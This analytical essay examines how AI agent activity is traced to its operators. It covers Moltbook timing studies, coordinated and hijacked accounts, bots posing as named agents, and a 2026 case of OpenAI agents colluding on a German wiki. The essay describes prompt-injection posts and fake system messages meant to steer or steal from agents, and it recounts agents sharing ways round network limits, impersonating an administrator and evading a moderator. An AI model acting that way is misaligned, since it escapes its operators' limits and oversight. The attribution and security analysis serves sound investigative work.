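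The opposite error is just as easy to produce. A person can write a hundred advertisements and have cron, the standard scheduler on Unix computers, publish one every four hours. The account's CoV will be close to zero, so Li's method will classify it as autonomous, although a person wrote every word. Li argues that a heartbeat rhythm is hard to fake because it takes sustained effort, but one line in a scheduler can maintain it. Li acknowledges in the paper's limitations that operators could schedule their prompts. Operators can also produce this rhythm without trying to fool anyone. *When Agents Talk* points out that an operator can write instructions for spam or manipulation into an agent's configuration files. An agent with such files will follow those instructions at each heartbeat.

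The accounts that Li labels autonomous also post too often for a four-hour heartbeat to explain. Their median is 11.3 posts a day, compared with 5.0 for the human-influenced accounts, and an agent that posts once every four hours makes only six. Several posts per waking could reach 11.3, but the bunching would raise the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between posts, so an account with that rate and a low CoV must be posting roughly every two hours. A 30-minute heartbeat doesn't explain that combination either, because an agent that makes 11.3 posts in 48 daily checks has a probability of about 0.24 of posting at each check, which gives a CoV of 0.87.

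A script set to post every two hours would fit. So would accounts that ran briefly and stopped, if Li calculated the daily rate only over the period when they were active. An agent that keeps to the four-hour heartbeat and scores below 0.5 should post between 4.5 and 6 times a day, and the median for the "human-influenced" group falls in that range.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li tested the labels by treating the shutdown as a natural experiment, an outside event that should affect the two groups differently, because there were no agents with known instructions to check the labels against. Every agent needed a new access key when the site returned. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall, and concluded that human-operated agents had come back first. This explanation is reasonable on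 its face, because someone actively prompting an agent would notice the failure and fix it, while an unattended agent would stay locked out until its owner checked on it.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Li reports the opposite. The autonomous share of active accounts rose from 9.2% in the few days before the shutdown to 47.9% in the few days after, then fell to 39.3%. Li's explanation is that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did because they supposedly needed no manual reconfiguration. That contradicts the statement that every agent needed a new key. Li presents both results as support for the method, but the shutdown didn't test the method if either order of return would have counted as support.

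The gap left by the shutdown could explain both results. An account that was active beforehand and posted within six hours of the restart must have a gap of about two days between posts. Over the ten days of data in the first version, that gap would give an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours a CoV of 1.17. The comparison group of all accounts includes many with no such gap, because they posted only before the shutdown or only after it. The early returners would therefore tend to look irregular even if nobody was directing them. The same agents can look regular in a window that starts at the restart, because it excludes the gap.

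Li also seems to have carried the six-hour test over from the first version without recalculating it. The 87.7% and 36.9% figures are the same in both versions, although the second uses a new rule and puts 54.8% of accounts above 1.0. The 36.9% figure is almost exactly the overall share in the first version.

The reported shutdown dates also conflict with records of activity on the platform. The Methods place the shutdown between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. But *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of how agents describe themselves, quotes Moltbook posts dated 1 and 2 February, and Li's own data includes 101 comments from four high-volume accounts on 2 February. One of the dates may be off by a day. Li acknowledges having worked under extreme time pressure with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

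### Content and ownership signals

If people are directing the irregular accounts, those accounts might differ from the regular ones in other ways too, and the first version reported that they did. The share of agents whose owner had an X account with no followers rose from 18.3% in the most regular group to 28.5% in the most irregular. The average score for promotional, task-like or forced "AI" language roughly doubled, from 0.057 to 0.118. These associations were weak, but the abstract stated that timing "converges with independent content, ownership, and network indicators". Li argued that if the timing measure captured only random variation, it would have no systematic relationship with content or owners.

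The relationship disappears in the second version, where the test for content gives P = 0.20 and the test for ownership P = 0.42. If timing were unrelated to either, chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong in 20% and 42% of samples respectively. Li now calls the lack of association informative, arguing that timing, content and ownership capture different dimensions of human involvement. This is possible, since an operator can advertise on a timer or chat with an agent at odd hours. But the first version said that a meaningless measure would produce this same result.

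There is an excuse for the content test but not for the ownership test. Li writes that scoring by a language model was unavailable for the larger dataset, which left only keyword matching. According to the Methods section, however, the model scored every post.

Findings that depended on the labels changed as well. In the first version, threads started by autonomous accounts averaged 24.8 comments, compared with 21.8 for threads started by human-influenced accounts, and Li suggested that agents preferred one another's unprompted writing. In the second, human-influenced threads averaged 24.3 comments and autonomous threads 14.7, and Li suggested that people write posts to draw replies. The result reversed when the data and classification rule changed, and Li had a plausible explanation each time, which is a good reason to distrust both explanations.

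### Where Moltbook's viral themes came from

Li's most widely noticed claim is about where six themes that spread in Moltbook's first days came from. For each theme, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing one, and looked up the CoV of the account that posted it. Li also compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | First appearance (UTC) | First poster's CoV | Fall in prevalence | Li's verdict |
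|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, the crustacean religion | 29 January, 20:40 | Above 1.0 | 2.9-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | 30 January, 01:01 | 0.88 | 7.2-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not stated | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
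| Secret languages | Not stated | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but chance could easily have produced this pattern, even if the CoV labels were perfect. Li could score only four of the first posters, and only 15.3% of all scored accounts were below 0.5, the range labelled autonomous. Four scored accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), and at least three of the four would score above 1.0 about 39% of the time.

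The count of human-seeded themes rose from three to four between the versions because Li changed the rule. A theme now counts as human-seeded if its first poster scores above 1.0 or if its prevalence more than halves after the restart. The second condition reclassified the anti-human manifestos, whose first poster is in the mixed band. Their share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. Li takes this drop as a sign that the manifestos depended on people who hadn't reconnected their agents.

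But the phrase "my human" fell by more than the three themes with irregular first posters, and Li doesn't attribute that phrase to people, because Moltbook's own instructions had suggested it. If a phrase suggested by the platform can fade over those days, a fashion among agents can too. More than 37,000 accounts also posted for the first time in the extended period, and a theme's share can shrink because other accounts are writing about something new.

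Li adds that 91% of the material on these themes appeared in top-level posts instead of replies, and infers that people were injecting it. But the dataset contains every post and only 11.6% of the comments, so top-level posts were bound to account for a large share of the material.

Li also argues from style for two themes. The first consciousness post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li thinks its sophistication fits careful human composition. The other argument concerns the absurd humour of the crustacean religion's founding post, which announced that 63 seats for prophets were still available. The language models of January 2026 could easily have written either post.

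The consciousness post may have come from an agent called Dominus, one of the more visibly automated accounts on the site. Lewis cites an early Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains", which closely matches Li's description. Neither Lewis nor Li makes the connection, so the match is only probable. On the night of 28 January, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type it. If Dominus was Li's first poster, an account with a high CoV for its posts was also publishing comments that only a program could have sent.

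That still leaves open whether Dominus's operator had told it to write about consciousness. Any such instruction was private, and neither the timing nor the text of the posts reveals it. The best evidence that people staged part of the Moltbook panic is still Harlan Stewart's tracing of individual screenshots, which doesn't depend on CoV but covers only the ones he checked. It remains unknown who started the religion or the manifestos.

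### Later timing studies

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the CoV for the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their 40-day dataset. Ninety-nine scored well above 0.7, their cut-off for irregular. Yet the median interval between actions for these agents was under four minutes, and the busiest agent took 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The study shows that an account can be highly irregular and still unmistakably automated, though it doesn't replicate Li's classification because it includes comments and uses a lower cut-off.

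This is because the activity came in bursts separated by long idle periods. Of 545,833 intervals, 26% were shorter than one second. Zerhoudi and colleagues think programs were sending actions in batches. They compared this pattern with a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. They consider it a natural model for an agent that decides separately about each post it sees. The intervals of a Poisson process have a CoV of exactly 1.0, so an agent that merely reacted to a busy feed would be right at Li's threshold for human influence.

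*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's thresholds to 10,659 agents matched with their human owners. The threshold of 1.0 flagged 2,142 of them (20.1%) as human-influenced. A second method, which flagged agents that met at least three of four timing criteria, picked out 942 (8.8%). That is less than half as many, and the sample had no labels to show which method was more accurate. Rough flags were still good enough for the study's robustness check, which removed the flagged agents and found that the main result, a resemblance between agents and their owners, hardly changed.

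Another approach is to examine what time of day agents post. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and takes this as a sign that people often triggered the posts. The pattern is some evidence that people influenced the timing, and it doesn't rely on a four-hour heartbeat. But many agents run on personal computers, and an agent on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid for the night, so the owner can affect when it posts without choosing anything it writes.

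Lewis makes a similar point in reply to Li. Agents may act off schedule because another account mentions them, an outside event triggers a run, the site limits their requests and they try again later, or their user runs out of paid model usage. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* gives an example from agents whose configuration the researchers controlled. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes. When a session hit a server or rate limit, the researchers disturbed this rhythm by manually restarting the session, occasionally at a higher or lower frequency, but only to keep the agents running.

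Lewis concludes that regular timing can be conclusive, while irregular timing is only evidence. This is right about automation, since an account that posts on the minute every half-hour for a week is not a person at a keyboard. But Lewis also uses very short intervals to rule out "human puppeteering", which goes too far if that term includes giving an agent orders. One of her cases is the agent eudaemon_0, which once published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. A program sent those comments, but the agent's operator could still have told it that morning which subjects to raise and which opinions to hold.

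### What posting times can still show

Timing is good evidence against manual typing, which is worth having on a site where anyone with a key could pose as an agent.

CoV might also provide some evidence of human direction, but nobody knows how much. To find out, researchers would need to run agents with recorded instructions on the same site, with the outages removed, leaving some alone and prompting others at will. Li calls for such controlled experiments. Until then, 54.8% is only the share of scored accounts with uneven posting, and the share that people were directing could be much higher or lower.

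Li's basic idea works better for comparing an account with its own past than with a universal threshold. Suppose an agent has posted every four hours, at seven minutes past the hour, for ten days. It then publishes a manifesto at forty minutes past the hour, between two scheduled posts, and goes back to its routine. Something other than the usual timer triggered that post, perhaps a message from the operator or a mention by another agent. An investigator can't determine which from the timestamp alone, but can use it to request the operator's or the model provider's logs for that minute.

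## Coordinated, hijacked and impersonated agents

Tracing an act to the person responsible usually starts with an account or the name a program gives. That works if each account has its own operator, the operator controls it, and the name is true. Someone who wants to avoid being identified can run many accounts, take over another person's agent, or have a program use another program's name.

### One operator behind many accounts

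Four Moltbook accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the 405,707 that Li had collected at the time. Li later put the site's total for fourteen days at 3.86 million comments, and the four accounts' known comments make up 3.4% of that.

Li concludes that a single person controlled all four, mainly because of their timing. At least two of the accounts commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. The accounts also chose similar targets, as between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for comments in general. On average they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

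Whether a 12-second gap is suspicious depends on how close together unrelated accounts would comment. Suppose two unrelated accounts each wait a random time before commenting, and the waits are exponentially distributed (many short and a few long) with an average of 12 minutes. The median gap between their comments would be 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 minutes, roughly forty times the gap Li found.

That calculation favours a link between the accounts, but it assumes that each account comments once per post and chooses when to comment independently of the others. EnronEnjoyer wrote 46,074 comments, an average of about one every two seconds if nearly all of them date from one day. Two scripts that fast, both working through the site's list of new posts, could often reach the same post within seconds even if unrelated people ran them. Another account, ClaudeOpenBot, wrote 8,337 comments in about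 ten hours on the same day. If the gaps between its comments and those of the four accounts were also around 12 seconds, the short gaps would show only that fast bots were reading the same list.

Of the four accounts' comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% date from 5 February. This is consistent with a planned flood, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments across the whole site peaked between 4 and 6 February. Because so many other accounts were busy at the same time, the shared date is weaker evidence that the four accounts were linked.

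Li also scored pairs of comments on how similar they were in meaning, with higher scores for more similar pairs. Pairs from the same account averaged 0.157 for the four accounts, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Li writes that this variety runs "counter to the single-operator hypothesis" and suggests either several operators or a deliberate effort to vary the text, although the paper elsewhere treats the single controller as established.

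The variety of the comments is weaker evidence against a single operator than it seems, because one person can give a model many different prompts. Comments from different accounts among the four were also about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. If the accounts were four agents with separate personalities, comments from the same account should be more alike. A single script that posted each comment from whichever account was free would produce this pattern, but four bland agents replying to unrelated posts might too, so the text neither confirms nor rules out a single operator.

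Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes several Moltbook accounts that are known to have had a single operator, because the security researchers who wrote it controlled them all from one place. The site suspended accounts that repeated a post, for 24 hours the first time and a week after that, so the team generated posts that differed in persona, structure and tone. An investigator who relied on similar wording could therefore have missed the connection between the accounts. The accounts also upvoted one another's posts, supplying 14 of the 35 upvotes on one of them.

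Similar wording can also make unrelated accounts look connected. Agents unconnected to Zenity Labs began republishing variations of the team's posts.

Identical text was nevertheless a large part of the evidence in two spam campaigns from 31 January that *When Agents Talk* identified. Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. One campaign repeated a slogan about trading karma and having "no more humans". The other included a fake system message meant to make agents upvote and follow. The researchers think a single operator was probably behind both accounts, which is reasonable given the matching names, text and date. But Moltbook's database was still open to outsiders that day, so the operator may not have been the accounts' registered owner.

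The same study classified 41,793 posts, or 18.28% of its sample, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. If that total includes all the spam, two accounts produced about 17% of the harmful posts. By contrast, one group of malicious posts, made up of cryptocurrency scam links, came from 112 accounts, with an average of about one post per account, based on the group's share of the total. The accounts could belong to 112 separate people or to one person using disposable accounts.

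Coordination evidence can link accounts through a shared script, schedule or controller. It can't identify the controller, and several people may have downloaded the same script or paid the same commenting service. It doesn't reveal the purpose either. Zenity Labs ran accounts with invented personas that upvoted each other and posted to steer agents to an outside website. This behaviour is typical of a scam, but the aim was to measure how many agents would respond. Li likewise accepts that the paper's methods can't distinguish malicious manipulation from testing or artistic performance. To identify the person behind linked accounts, an investigator needs records that the public can't see, such as registration emails, payments and IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet).

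### When an outsider takes over an agent

Suppose Ana runs an agent and Ben wants to use it. Ben can write a post containing instructions that the agent will follow, or he can steal one of Ana's keys. In either case, the account is the agent's, Ana is the operator, and Ben is the author of the act, but the two methods leave different records.

| What happened | What the platform sees | What Ana's own logs show |
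|---|---|---|
| Ana ordered the act | Ana's key, usual IP address | Ana's order, then the act |
| Ben's text steered the agent | Ana's key, usual IP address | Ben's text, then the act |
| Ben stole her key to the platform | Ana's key, often a new IP address | No matching act |
| Ben stole her key to the model provider | An account of Ben's choosing | No matching act |

In the last case, Ben runs his own agent but Ana pays for it, and the model provider's records list her as the customer. The malicious posts in *When Agents Talk* included attempts to steal both kinds of key.

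Ana's logs are useful evidence only if she is honest. She could delete her order, or post by hand with her own key and then claim that someone had stolen it. She could also put the instructions on a web page herself and send her agent to read them, so that her logs would show her as the victim of an attack. An investigator could test her story by finding out who published the page, when it appeared and whether other agents that read it behaved the same way.

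Some hijackings also alter the evidence. *When Agents Talk* found posts that tried to get agents to install files that change their behaviour or permissions. If an agent installs one, the outsider's instructions are stored alongside the operator's, and someone inspecting the configuration weeks later could mistake them for the operator's own. Other posts offered cheap or free access to a model through an unknown server. Whoever runs that server can read every prompt and send back altered replies, which the agent's log would record as the model's output.

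The study didn't measure whether any agent obeyed these posts, but Zenity Labs tested this with a harmless request to visit a web page. In preliminary tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude models mostly ignored obvious injection attempts but responded to posts that resembled ordinary discussion. On Moltbook, the request drew visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries in less than a week.

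The number of IP addresses may differ from the number of agents, because one agent can use several addresses, several agents can share one, and a person or a search engine's crawler could follow the same link. Visiting a page is also a minor request for a program that browses the web, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 agents would have handed over a password.

It does show how misleading a trail of addresses could be. If the link had led to the target of an attack, the target's logs would have listed more than 1,000 addresses, 468 of them in the United States. These would have located the hijacked agents, not the hijacker, and most of the agents' owners would probably have known nothing about the attack. An agent might also have acted on a copy of the post that another agent had republished, which would add a step to tracing the original author.

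An attacker can hijack an agent without giving it any text to read. Financial Express' *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in the Mac version of Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. The flaw let another program on the same computer exploit an unencrypted configuration setting without special privileges. An investigator who searched only the web pages and messages the agent had read would miss this kind of attack.

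### Bots that pose as agents

A program visiting a website usually sends a user-agent string, a line of text giving its name and version. Whoever writes the program can put any name there. In October 2026 an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a widely used consumer agent, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The figures come from one vendor, Cequence, which sells bot protection, and the article doesn't name the agent.

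Impersonating an AI agent is useful to attackers because websites now let agents do more than read pages. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* explains that security teams used to assume that good bots only read. An agent that books a hotel also has to submit forms, so a site that accepts bookings from agents must allow this, and a malicious bot can claim the same permission. Radware, the security company whose research the article describes, warned of this a year before the marketplace attack. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025) expressed "high confidence" that attackers were using bots to impersonate agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

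Estimates of how often bots impersonate AI agents vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports Cequence's finding that 63% of visits claiming to come from Perplexity's agents were looking for passwords, keys or other secrets. Cequence cautioned that this did not show Perplexity was behind them. DataDome found that nearly 2.4% of requests in the name of PerplexityBot were fraudulent, the highest rate among the agents it examined. The two companies protect different customers and may not have counted the same Perplexity programs. Both also sell bot detection. Both companies' data show that impersonation happens, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

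A site can check the name an agent gives by comparing its IP address with those the named company uses. HUMAN Security's *CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic* describes such a check, in which a significant share of requests claiming to be from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots came from other addresses. This can expose a false name, but it doesn't reveal who used it. Signed requests would make names harder to fake.

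The marketplace could recognise an attack without knowing who was visiting, because a visitor that only ever fails to sign in is not a customer. At another company, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence (2026) says it blocked 3.09 million of them because the programs never opened a normal browser session before trying to log in. The programs had just 118 distinct technical fingerprints, but the number of attackers could be higher or lower, since one attacker can use several tools and several attackers can share the same tool.

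Behaviour is less helpful when a visit succeeds. According to HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026), an agent that browses quickly and completes a purchase could be somebody's shopping assistant or part of a fraud. To tell which, the site would need to know whether the cardholder had authorised the purchase.

### Agents that pass as people

Cequence's data also include a genuine agent that looked like a person. According to Help Net Security, automated traffic began reaching a large telecom carrier the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent identified itself to the carrier's site as a normal desktop browser. It signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts.

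A browser update exposed the disguise. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost nothing to around 98% in 48 hours, which suggests that one operator was managing the whole fleet. As with the comments on Moltbook, this was evidence that the activity was linked, but it couldn't show which customer had asked for a particular visit or whether the customer had approved each step. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

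An agent's developer may have a commercial reason to hide it, because sites can block agents that identify themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* found 100 entries in Amazon's robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, that each instructed a named program to stay off the entire site. Meta hadn't published a name for Muse that Amazon could add to the file. Amazon still blocked Muse on 20 September, complaining in part that the agent "doesn't identify itself when it browses".

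Perplexity had made a similar choice with Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. It decided not to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon see when the agent was active, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a normal Chrome browser.

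Concealment alone is not evidence of malice. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* describes software that labels Muse a "bad" bot because Muse doesn't declare its identity. The company explains that the label doesn't by itself indicate malicious activity, but a website owner who saw only the label could easily assume that it did.

The carrier's detection method also depended on the agent using a centrally managed fleet of browsers. Muse can now work in the user's own copy of Chrome, through an extension described in Infobae's *Meta lanzó una extensión de Chrome* (2026). It can use any site where the user is already signed in, and Meta warns that websites may attribute its activity to the user. A sudden change of browser version would no longer expose the agent, because it would be using the same browser as the user.

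This becomes a problem when the agent does something its user didn't request. Meta employees described such actions by Muse in internal messages, according to Infobae's summary of a Reuters investigation. A Meta spokesman called the examples isolated incidents. If Muse placed an unwanted order through the extension, the shop's records could show an ordinary purchase by a signed-in customer.

### False flags

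A bot that falsely uses Perplexity's name is a crude false flag, because it directs suspicion at an innocent company. A more elaborate false flag imitates another attacker's habits, which Saunders argued in IT Brew is easier with AI. Even without deception, habits may become less useful for identifying attackers, because two unrelated criminals who leave the details to the same model could end up with similar code, tools and phrasing.

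Language has similar limits as evidence. National Law Review's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Target Company Websites* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company NorForge attributed a campaign against 1,200 websites to a "Chinese-speaking criminal". The operator supplied simple tactics, and the agents broke into more than 100 of the sites. The researcher could browse one of the campaign's working directories, and files an attacker didn't expect anyone to see are probably better evidence than a message left for the victim. But a model can write Chinese for an operator who doesn't speak it, and even correctly identifying an operator's language doesn't establish their nationality or connect them to a government.

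Sherrod DeGrippo of the security company Palo Alto Networks tells IT Brew that analysts may need different methods of attribution. A sensible start would be to weight each clue by how hard it is to fake. Changing a user-agent string takes one line of text, and changing a writing style takes a short prompt. A false IP address requires a proxy or someone else's computer. A hijacked agent is harder to attribute because its account, key and address are all genuine, so an investigator can verify all three and still accuse the wrong person.

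### Telling an overstepping agent from an intruder

A company's security team may have to decide whether unusual activity comes from an attacker or from one of its own agents. In IT Brew, Paul Reid of AttackIQ advises teams to first establish which tools and data their agents normally use, although many organisations lack the monitoring to do this. His colleague Jon Baker looks for actions that make no sense for the agent's role and then examines what happened before and after them.

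Suppose an agent that prepares sales reports tries to open the payroll database. If it is overstepping its task, the logs should show that someone assigned it a report and that it started normally under its own credential. It may have tried to find the same figures elsewhere first. An intruder's attempt is more likely to follow an unfamiliar login and be accompanied by steps that don't help write a report, such as creating a way back into the network, acquiring higher permissions or moving to other machines. Baker recommends watching for these steps because attackers usually need them before they can do anything else.

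None of these signs is conclusive. An agent trying to finish its report might give itself extra permissions, or create a new key because the old one stopped working. Speed is even less useful. Reid describes agents as acting with "overwhelming speed", which helps distinguish software from a person but not the company's software from an attacker's.

A hijacked internal agent is even harder to recognise, because it starts normally, on the company's own machine and with a valid credential, before it begins to serve an outsider. A security team that checked only the credential would conclude that the agent had overstepped. The team might then tighten the agent's permissions but leave the document containing the attacker's instructions where the next agent will read it. To find that document, the team needs a record of what the agent read just before its behaviour changed.

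## Tracing agents from public records: the 2026 OpenAI cases

On 4 September 2026, four researchers published evidence that thousands of AI agents had used an old German wiki as a message board. They attributed the agents to OpenAI without access to its logs. OpenAI confirmed the attribution the next day, so readers can check how much the public evidence had established.

### What the wiki recorded

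Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen had been searching the open web for agents acting without authorisation. Their report, collusion.wiki, is mainly about DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents first saved text there on 24 May, and from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. They were answering timed research questions and used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and share ways round the limits on their network access. They were apparently meant to have read-only access to the web.

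The published counts differ. collusion.wiki gives about 18,000 posts across several sites, including about 17,000 edits on DseWiki, under more than 3,700 names. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper carrying a report by the news agency EFE, gives 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The smaller figures probably count only edits whose text was saved. *Explore like your agent did*, an anonymous site with a searchable copy of the archive, also lists 3,103 names. DseWiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, and some deleted pages are permanently lost, so an archive would hold fewer edits than the agents made. Both sets of figures average nearly five edits per name, as expected if one is an incomplete copy of the other.

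Neither 3,103 nor 3,700 is a count of agents, because a name was whatever an agent typed when it saved a page.

### What each clue is worth

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26. Names are the easiest clue to fake, and a model can be wrong about who made it, for instance if its training data included a lot of ChatGPT text. The dates in the names are more informative. The researchers think each agent believed it was running on a different, randomly assigned date, and that agents used these dates to tell one another apart. Someone trying to frame OpenAI would have had little reason to invent that detail. The dates suggest that the agents had a common setup, but they don't identify who ran it.

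The wiki also recorded the IP address behind each edit, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily. An IP address takes more effort to fake than a name, but anyone can rent a machine on Azure. The 98.5% is a share of edits, not the probability that OpenAI was responsible. Nor are the 17,000 edits separate pieces of evidence, because a single decision about where to run the agents would explain nearly all of them. Suppose OpenAI would certainly have used Azure and one in four other possible operators (an invented figure) would have done so. The Azure addresses would then multiply the odds that it was OpenAI by four, and they would do the same if there had been only 170 edits.

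The remaining 1.5%, or about 255 edits, could have come from the same agents. In a summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Larsen says the agents also used addresses from Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* rightly calls the names and the Azure addresses suggestive but not conclusive. It argues that the agents' behaviour raises confidence in the attribution, since they shared tactics and made backup pages when a moderator began deleting their work. That behaviour is good evidence that the agents worked together, but much weaker evidence of who ran them, because another company's agents could have done the same.

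The requests to read the wiki's pages were better evidence of which company's models the agents used. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from ChatGPT-User, the tool OpenAI's models use to open web pages on demand. The researchers counted 380,901 of these requests in June. They came from addresses that OpenAI lists as its own, so the tool's name was genuine. A person could generate a few by asking ChatGPT to open the page, but generating hundreds of thousands, timed to follow edits from Azure, would take a large operation that would itself be using OpenAI's service.

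collusion.wiki therefore narrows the field to two candidates: OpenAI, or a customer running OpenAI's models on machines it had rented from Azure. OpenAI would be the agents' operator in one case and only their model provider in the other.

The tasks suggest that OpenAI ran the agents. They usually had five rounds of questions about public statistics, such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. After a long break, it could have as little as 65 seconds for a follow-up. Many agents received identical questions. This looks like a training exercise or a test, and the researchers couldn't find a public one that matched. Running so many agents for six weeks would also have been expensive for anyone outside an AI company. But a rich customer, perhaps another AI developer, could have written its own private test.

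Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) said the exercise was probably a test of hacking ability, but these questions don't fit that description. This matters because someone who sets a hacking test has asked for some kind of hacking, while someone who asks about tobacco has not.

The researchers also argue that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried, such as impersonating the wiki's administrator. This is weaker evidence that the operation was internal, since safeguards sometimes fail.

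From 21 June, visitors from 13 new addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI browsed the wiki as a person would. The origin of these visits is hard to fake, because loading pages from those addresses requires access to OpenAI's network. The evidence is weaker for another 42 addresses, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI employees because the visits followed very similar patterns. The visits from the 13 addresses show that people at OpenAI were reading the wiki more than ten weeks before the report appeared, but they don't show why.

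The agents stopped on 22 June, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only on 1 and 2 July. If the visits were unrelated and the agents were equally likely to stop on any day in a 30-day period, the chance of their stopping on the day of the first visits or the day after would be about 7%. The true chance is probably higher, because the surge of 16 June could have both attracted visitors and led the wiki's moderator to shut the agents out.

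Other evidence makes it unlikely that the moderator stopped the agents. According to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the moderator first cleaned up after the agents on 2 June, and they kept posting. Cable, Chiu and colleagues later found, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), that similar requests at an unrelated web service collapsed on the day the agents stopped posting on the wiki. The wiki's moderator had no control over that service, so whoever ran the agents probably stopped them.

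The visits and the sudden stop don't rule out that a customer was running the agents. If OpenAI had noticed a customer's agents misbehaving, its employees might have read the same pages and then closed the account. The public evidence that the agents used OpenAI's models was very strong. It was probable but not certain that OpenAI also operated them, based mostly on the tasks and the cost.

### OpenAI's confirmation

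OpenAI did not at first confirm that the agents were its own. A spokesperson told EFE that the company was reviewing the report and would not call the episode a hack, according to ABC Color. The spokesperson also said that the incident was unrelated to the July attack on Hugging Face. On 5 September OpenAI said that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

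OpenAI's admission removed the doubt about whether a customer was responsible. A company has little reason to claim responsibility falsely for something this embarrassing, so the admission is more credible than a denial would have been. But OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the activity. Reuters had reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had known for weeks. The visits of 21 June suggest that some employees knew earlier, although an employee who opens a strange page may not understand what it is or tell anyone senior.

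The scope of the admission is also unclear. Reuters paraphrased it as referring to more than one wiki site, but five days later Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one.

### Following the trail to other sites

Within hours of the report's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing links to other sites where agents had posted. He had given the researchers' data to his own agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. By 10 September Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and Axios reported that nobody had yet traced the activity on most of the new sites to a company. The volunteers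 could read what the agents had written but couldn't see who was running them. Tracing had been unusually easy on DseWiki because the site publicly logged its visitors' addresses.

Publishing the agents' names also made the names less useful as evidence. Anyone can now call an account OAIResearchMar26, so a matching name on a new post is weak evidence. A match on a post from May or June is much better evidence if the site's dates are reliable, because hardly anyone had seen the originals by then.

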